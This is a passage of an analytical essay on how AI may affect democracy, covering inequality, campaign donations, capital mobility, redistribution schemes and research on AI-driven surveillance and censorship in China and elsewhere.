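But the process can fail at several points. If people who lose their jobs stop voting, as many poorer Europeans have done, politicians have less reason to help them. Business may withdraw its support for public education, because an AI firm that needs only a few thousand workers gains little from paying for everyone else's schooling. Voters with no prospect of a well-paid AI job may prefer cash to training. Boix expects politics to become more contentious because spending would no longer help both sides.

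Voters can also respond to hardship by electing someone who damages democracy. In an essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Stokes describes how people left behind by economic change responded to ethnonationalist and populist politicians who told them that established parties did not care about them. Electing such leaders can reduce inequality without protecting democratic institutions. Rau and Stokes note that incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, while both presidents eroded democracy.

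### Money in politics

Re-equilibration also requires politicians to answer to voters more than to donors. Boix worries that AI's owners will use their growing wealth to influence politicians and obtain laws that keep out competitors. In the United States, the top 0.01 percent of households by income gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent by 2012. Trade unions once gave about as much as these households, but by 2012 they gave a quarter as much.

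The New York Times' *The Scale of Billionaires' Campaign Donations Is Overwhelming U.S. Politics* reports that 300 billionaires and their immediate families gave more than $3 billion in the 2024 federal elections, or 19 percent of all contributions. Five presidential elections earlier, billionaires' share was 0.3 percent. The 2012 figure covers a much larger group, the more than 10,000 households in the top 0.01 percent, so the lower 2024 figure does not mean that the share of the rich has halved since then.

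Wealthy donors do not all want the same thing. The 100 largest billionaire donor families gave $2.6 billion in 2024, with 70 percent going to committees supporting Republicans and 23 percent to committees supporting Democrats, according to Americans for Tax Fairness' *Billionaires Buying Elections*. Boix cites research by the political scientist Larry Bartels in which members of Congress held views closer to those of their wealthy constituents than to those of their poor ones. Donors buying influence could explain this, but so could the fact that many politicians are wealthy themselves.

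Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, are more pessimistic than Boix. They expect inequality to increase elite influence, corruption, populism and discontent, all of which weaken democracy. A weaker democracy then does less to reduce inequality, so both problems grow. A sudden shock such as mass unemployment could speed up the process until society settles into a new equilibrium with large income gaps and little influence for ordinary citizens.

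Boix mostly agrees with Bell and Korinek about the forces involved but disagrees about which is stronger. If the winners gain influence more slowly than politicians respond to the voters who are losing out, society moves back towards its old equilibrium. Otherwise it moves further away. The rise in large donations is a reason to take Bell and Korinek's version seriously, but neither side measures the two speeds.

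### Can the owners of AI leave?

Boix expects AI to make wealth more mobile, and its owners therefore less afraid of voters, since firms can use digital know-how almost anywhere.

The political economists Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue in *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019) that advanced firms are much less mobile than this, because their most valuable knowledge lies in groups of skilled people who work near one another. A firm can copy its software to another country, but it cannot easily move a city's engineers, universities and suppliers. Governments therefore keep considerable power over such firms. Iversen and Soskice do not think this power turns owners against democracy, because educated voters, who have good jobs in the advanced industries or hope their children will, want those industries to prosper.

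Their argument fits quasi-automation better than full automation. As long as AI firms need highly skilled workers, they have a reason to stay where those workers live, although fewer voters would share in the benefits. If machines replaced these workers too, the firms would no longer have that reason to stay.

Data centres would still tie firms to a country, but a firm that cannot move an existing data centre can build its next one elsewhere. Computer chips also go out of date quickly, so a government that taxes existing data centres heavily may lose their replacements to other countries.

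Even if Boix is right about capital mobility, that mobility makes re-equilibration harder to fund. In the unequal society of the worked example, the possibility of capital leaving cuts the tax from 50 percent to about 14 percent and the transfer each person receives from 0.375 to 0.13 of average income. Owners accept democracy more readily, but the government has only about a third as much money to help people who lose their jobs.

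In a footnote, Boix mentions the more radical possibility that AI might process information well enough for a state planner to run the economy as efficiently as markets do. Whoever controlled the state could then control most income, so an election defeat would do much more harm to the losing side.

### Boix's remedies

Boix's main remedy is to educate people for work that complements AI, including through methods such as active learning that prepare them for flexible and creative jobs. This education would not raise anyone's wages under full automation.

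He also recommends antitrust policy to stop a closed elite from forming. Breaking up a company does not spread its ownership, since the same shareholders own the new companies. It can still reduce monopoly profits, and competing firms are less likely to lobby for the same laws. Bell and Korinek support antitrust too, but they also want to steer research towards AI that assists workers and end tax rules that favour machines over employees.

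To reduce donors' influence, Boix would limit corporate donations and adopt a scheme by the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres. Every citizen would receive a voucher for a fixed sum to give to candidates. Private donations would pass through a blind trust, so candidates could not verify who gave what. Even $20 vouchers for the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024 would total $3.1 billion, about as much as the billionaires gave. The scheme's weakness is that donors could bypass the trust by buying advertisements independently, and the Supreme Court has protected much of this spending since 2010.

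Boix is sceptical of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He argues that it would reduce people's incentives to work and study, let employers pay lower wages, and anger voters with permanent jobs. These objections apply in an economy that still has plenty of work, but they are much weaker under full automation, when there are no wages to cut and no jobs to discourage people from taking.

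Boix prefers universal basic capital, a grant of assets to each person at birth, possibly funded by a tax on robots. Recipients could spend only the returns, and only as adults. He thinks this would encourage people to manage their money actively. He would introduce it only if AI created a permanently unemployed class.

The idea follows from his theory, because people who own capital have less reason to vote for taxing it. But the grants would have to be very large. Under full automation, a median voter with three-quarters as much capital as the average person would still want a tax of 25 percent. To give everyone that much, a government would have to redistribute most of the country's wealth, which is what the rich feared democracy would do.

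Even a modest version, with $250,000 set aside at birth for each of the roughly 3.6 million children born in the United States each year, would cost about $900 billion annually. At a return of 4 percent, each deposit would grow to about $500,000 by age 18 and then pay $20,000 a year. If the government started only after the jobs had gone, the first payments would arrive 18 years later and would not go to the workers who had lost those jobs. A basic income could help those workers immediately.

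## How AI changes what governments and their opponents know

AI's economic effects change how much people could lose in an election. AI also changes how hard it is for a government to keep opponents out of power, which is easier when the government knows who they are and what they plan. Boix expects this to help whoever already governs, especially in authoritarian states.

Boix's argument about information is mainly about state power, and he sets aside misinformation and polarisation on social media. Others put more weight on these problems. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), for example, predicts that economic trends in media and technology will further weaken sources of trustworthy information.

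### Who would protest, and who is loyal?

People who oppose a government have to coordinate. Joining a protest of ten people is much more dangerous than joining one of a hundred thousand, so people want to know whether others will come. Boix takes this point from the economist Timur Kuran, who used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 were such a surprise.

Suppose ten people dislike their government. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one person is already protesting, the third if two are, and so on. If they can see one another, all ten end up protesting. If the police arrest the first person, or censors hide that person's protest, the other nine stay at home even though they dislike the government as much as before.

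Until the first protest, all ten people look loyal, so a dictator also has an information problem. He cannot tell sincere supporters from people who pretend out of fear or self-interest. The pretenders may include his own officials, who could abandon him once they think it is safe.

Repression takes fewer resources when better information lets a government target it. A government that knows only that ten organisers live in a district of 1,000 people has to detain everyone to be sure of catching them, but if it knows their names, it can detain just those ten. Boix adds that targeted repression angers fewer bystanders and is less likely to bring international sanctions.

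### Three ways governments use information

Boix describes three ways AI could strengthen a government. One is by helping it learn about public grievances from what people do online. The Chinese state has long monitored social media for complaints and adjusted its policies in response. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny said in 2010 that the internet was "some kind of a focus group" for the Russian government, which liked to do what people wanted as long as this didn't conflict with its own interests.

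Language models suit this work because they can sort and summarise huge numbers of posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who asked ChatGPT for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. OpenAI thought the requests came from individuals rather than institutions. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports an earlier case, in which the people behind a monitoring tool used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales material. They claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. These cases show that people are trying to build such systems, but not how well the systems work.

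Governments can also identify and track individual opponents. This used to require agents who followed people and filed reports, which limited how many people a state could watch. China approved its Golden Shield Project in 1998 to build population databases and tools for tracking identities and monitoring the internet. It later connected these to street cameras and facial recognition. By 2017 the network had 176 million cameras, and China was testing software to pick out particular voices in phone calls.

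More recently, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The status reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers. Its tactics included filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forging documents and impersonating American officials. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics, but it can see only what people do with its own models.

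The remaining channel is shaping public discussion. Boix's examples are fake news about opponents, favourable news from supposedly independent sources, selective censorship and campaigns to mobilise supporters. The same Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, which had generated batches of comments for social media accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world.

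Propaganda that costs little to produce may still reach few people. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were much more popular. Governments that already control popular media therefore have an advantage.

Censorship can also reach private conversations. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says that AI now scans content first on Chinese platforms, and human censors decide the ambiguous cases.

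### Does surveillance prevent unrest?

Governments buy more surveillance where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to measure whether surveillance prevents protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, address this problem with data on Chinese prefectures, the level of government below provinces. They collected 9,267 unrest events from news reports between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these were protests. The rest were demands, for example for material aid or a change of leadership, and threats, for example to boycott. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms.

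Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest led to more purchases in the next quarter. They compared each prefecture with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes. Because something else, such as economic growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, they repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather when there was unrest elsewhere in China.

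They then asked whether facial recognition reduced later unrest. They checked if weather that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures where security agencies had already bought more of the technology. Simply comparing prefectures with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, since unrest is one reason for buying it.

| Change of one standard deviation | Estimated result |
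|---|---|
| More unrest | Facial-recognition purchases rise by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 using weather |
| More facial recognition already bought by security agencies | Weather's effect on unrest is 25 to 29% smaller |
| More facial recognition and cameras together | Weather's effect on unrest is 62 to 70% smaller |
| More AI already bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals | Weather's effect on unrest is about 5% smaller, which could be chance |

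There is strong evidence that unrest causes purchases of facial recognition, but weaker evidence that these purchases reduce unrest. Although the weather is close to random, the amount of facial recognition a prefecture owns is not, so prefectures with more of it may differ in other ways that also prevent unrest. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations, including past unrest and local politicians' hopes of promotion, and none accounted for the result. The estimate for facial recognition alone is significant at the 5 percent level in two versions of the analysis and only at the 10 percent level in the other two.

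The study also provides better evidence that facial recognition dampens weather-related surges of unrest than that it reduces unrest overall. By the same estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduces unrest in average weather by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Other results support Boix's claim that technology makes repression cheaper. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But Law says it is uncertain whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of domestic security, and cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on it in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

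In the PNAS study *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) find that advances in AI and communication technology hindered democracy over the previous ten years in many of the countries they studied. They attribute this to "technology complementarity". Both rulers and civil society groups can use these technologies, but the side that gains more is the one whose existing resources the technologies make more useful. That is usually the government, because it has administrative data that civil society groups cannot easily get.

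This explanation fits Boix's argument, but a correlation across countries is weaker evidence of causation than the Chinese study. A ruler who is already tightening control may buy more technology, just as Chinese prefectures did after unrest. The cross-country study also groups AI with older communication technology, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Most of the decade it covers came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

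### Can opponents still organise?

Digital tools also help opponents find one another. In 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond called the internet a "liberation technology" because citizens could use it to expose wrongdoing and organise protests. Boix replies that researchers have found little evidence that digital tools help movements democratise authoritarian states. Beraja and colleagues cite more recent research that found social media supported protest movements in a range of countries. Both findings can be true, since a movement can grow without bringing down a government.

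In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's zero-covid policy by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, but it also detained some of the protesters. Boix had predicted that surveillance would make physical protest less likely unless it was sudden, spontaneous and massive, and that opponents might turn to cyberattacks instead. But Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the movement had grown over months despite heavy censorship, and that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise. Dissent might have risen faster without surveillance, so the trend alone doesn't show that surveillance has failed.

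### How fear corrupts a ruler's data

People who fear a repressive government censor themselves or use coded language, which leaves the government less useful information for training AI. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Using Chinese censorship data and an experiment with AI, Yang finds that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases, especially during political crises, and that more data does not easily fix this.

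Data from freer countries can help censors, however, because people there openly discuss forbidden subjects. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe how text from democracies improves the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression, while censorship and propaganda affect the output of AI that democracies develop. Law thinks foreign data is only a partial solution, because people on Chinese platforms use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear elsewhere.

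Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that prediction also produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Raising the threshold for suspicion reduces the false alarms but misses more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible.

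A government could cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 by adding a second check that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes. But independent evidence is hard to find. If both checks use data from frightened citizens and from officials who want to look competent, they will make many of the same mistakes.

Governments can also use force when information isn't enough to keep control. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. The cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. In Boix's terms, weapons kept exclusion possible after surveillance failed to prevent the uprising.

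### Do strong institutions prevent abuse?

Boix expects democracies with a working constitution and a strong civil society to prevent governments and large companies from abusing AI. An American case supports him only in part. In March 2025, US officials told reporters about Catch and Revoke, a State Department programme that uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that the department can cancel their visas. Academic associations sued over the government's broader policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that it violated the First Amendment.

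Civil society and a court resisted, as Boix would expect, but the ruling came about six months after the first arrests. The court also did not decide whether the government may use AI to search the accounts.

The risk may be greatest in countries that fall between Boix's two cases, robust democracy and authoritarian rule. Carrozza and colleagues note that China built its system over decades on a dense network of local officials and informers, whereas other governments can now buy much of the technology ready-made. They name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested countries. Chinese demand for surveillance encourages firms to supply this market. Beraja and colleagues found that firms became three times as likely to start exporting after winning their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest.

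### Boix's remedies for state surveillance

Boix recommends strict privacy laws and independent boards to supervise how governments and companies use information. Privacy laws could reduce the data advantage that Chu and colleagues describe, provided they cover security agencies and the data those agencies buy from companies. Carrozza and colleagues warn that a facial-recognition network is difficult to remove once a government has connected it to national identity records. A board could refuse the purchase if it were set up before a government buys such a network. Otherwise, it might have to supervise a system that a less democratic government will inherit.

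These remedies depend on the government obeying independent bodies, so they are weakest where surveillance is most dangerous. In 2019, Moscow's metro surveillance system identified a man who had protested alone. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before. The ruling set a precedent for the court's member states but did not restrain Russia.

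Boix proposes an international effort to get information past state censors to people living under such governments, using satellites and peer-to-peer networks, which connect users' devices directly. This would help opponents coordinate, although a government can ban satellite receivers or jam their signals. Yang's findings suggest that open discussion also gives censors better data for training their AI. Law therefore advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot learn the coded language people use inside China. Private peer-to-peer messages would give censors less to learn from than public posts, but would also reach fewer of the people waiting to see whether anyone else will protest.
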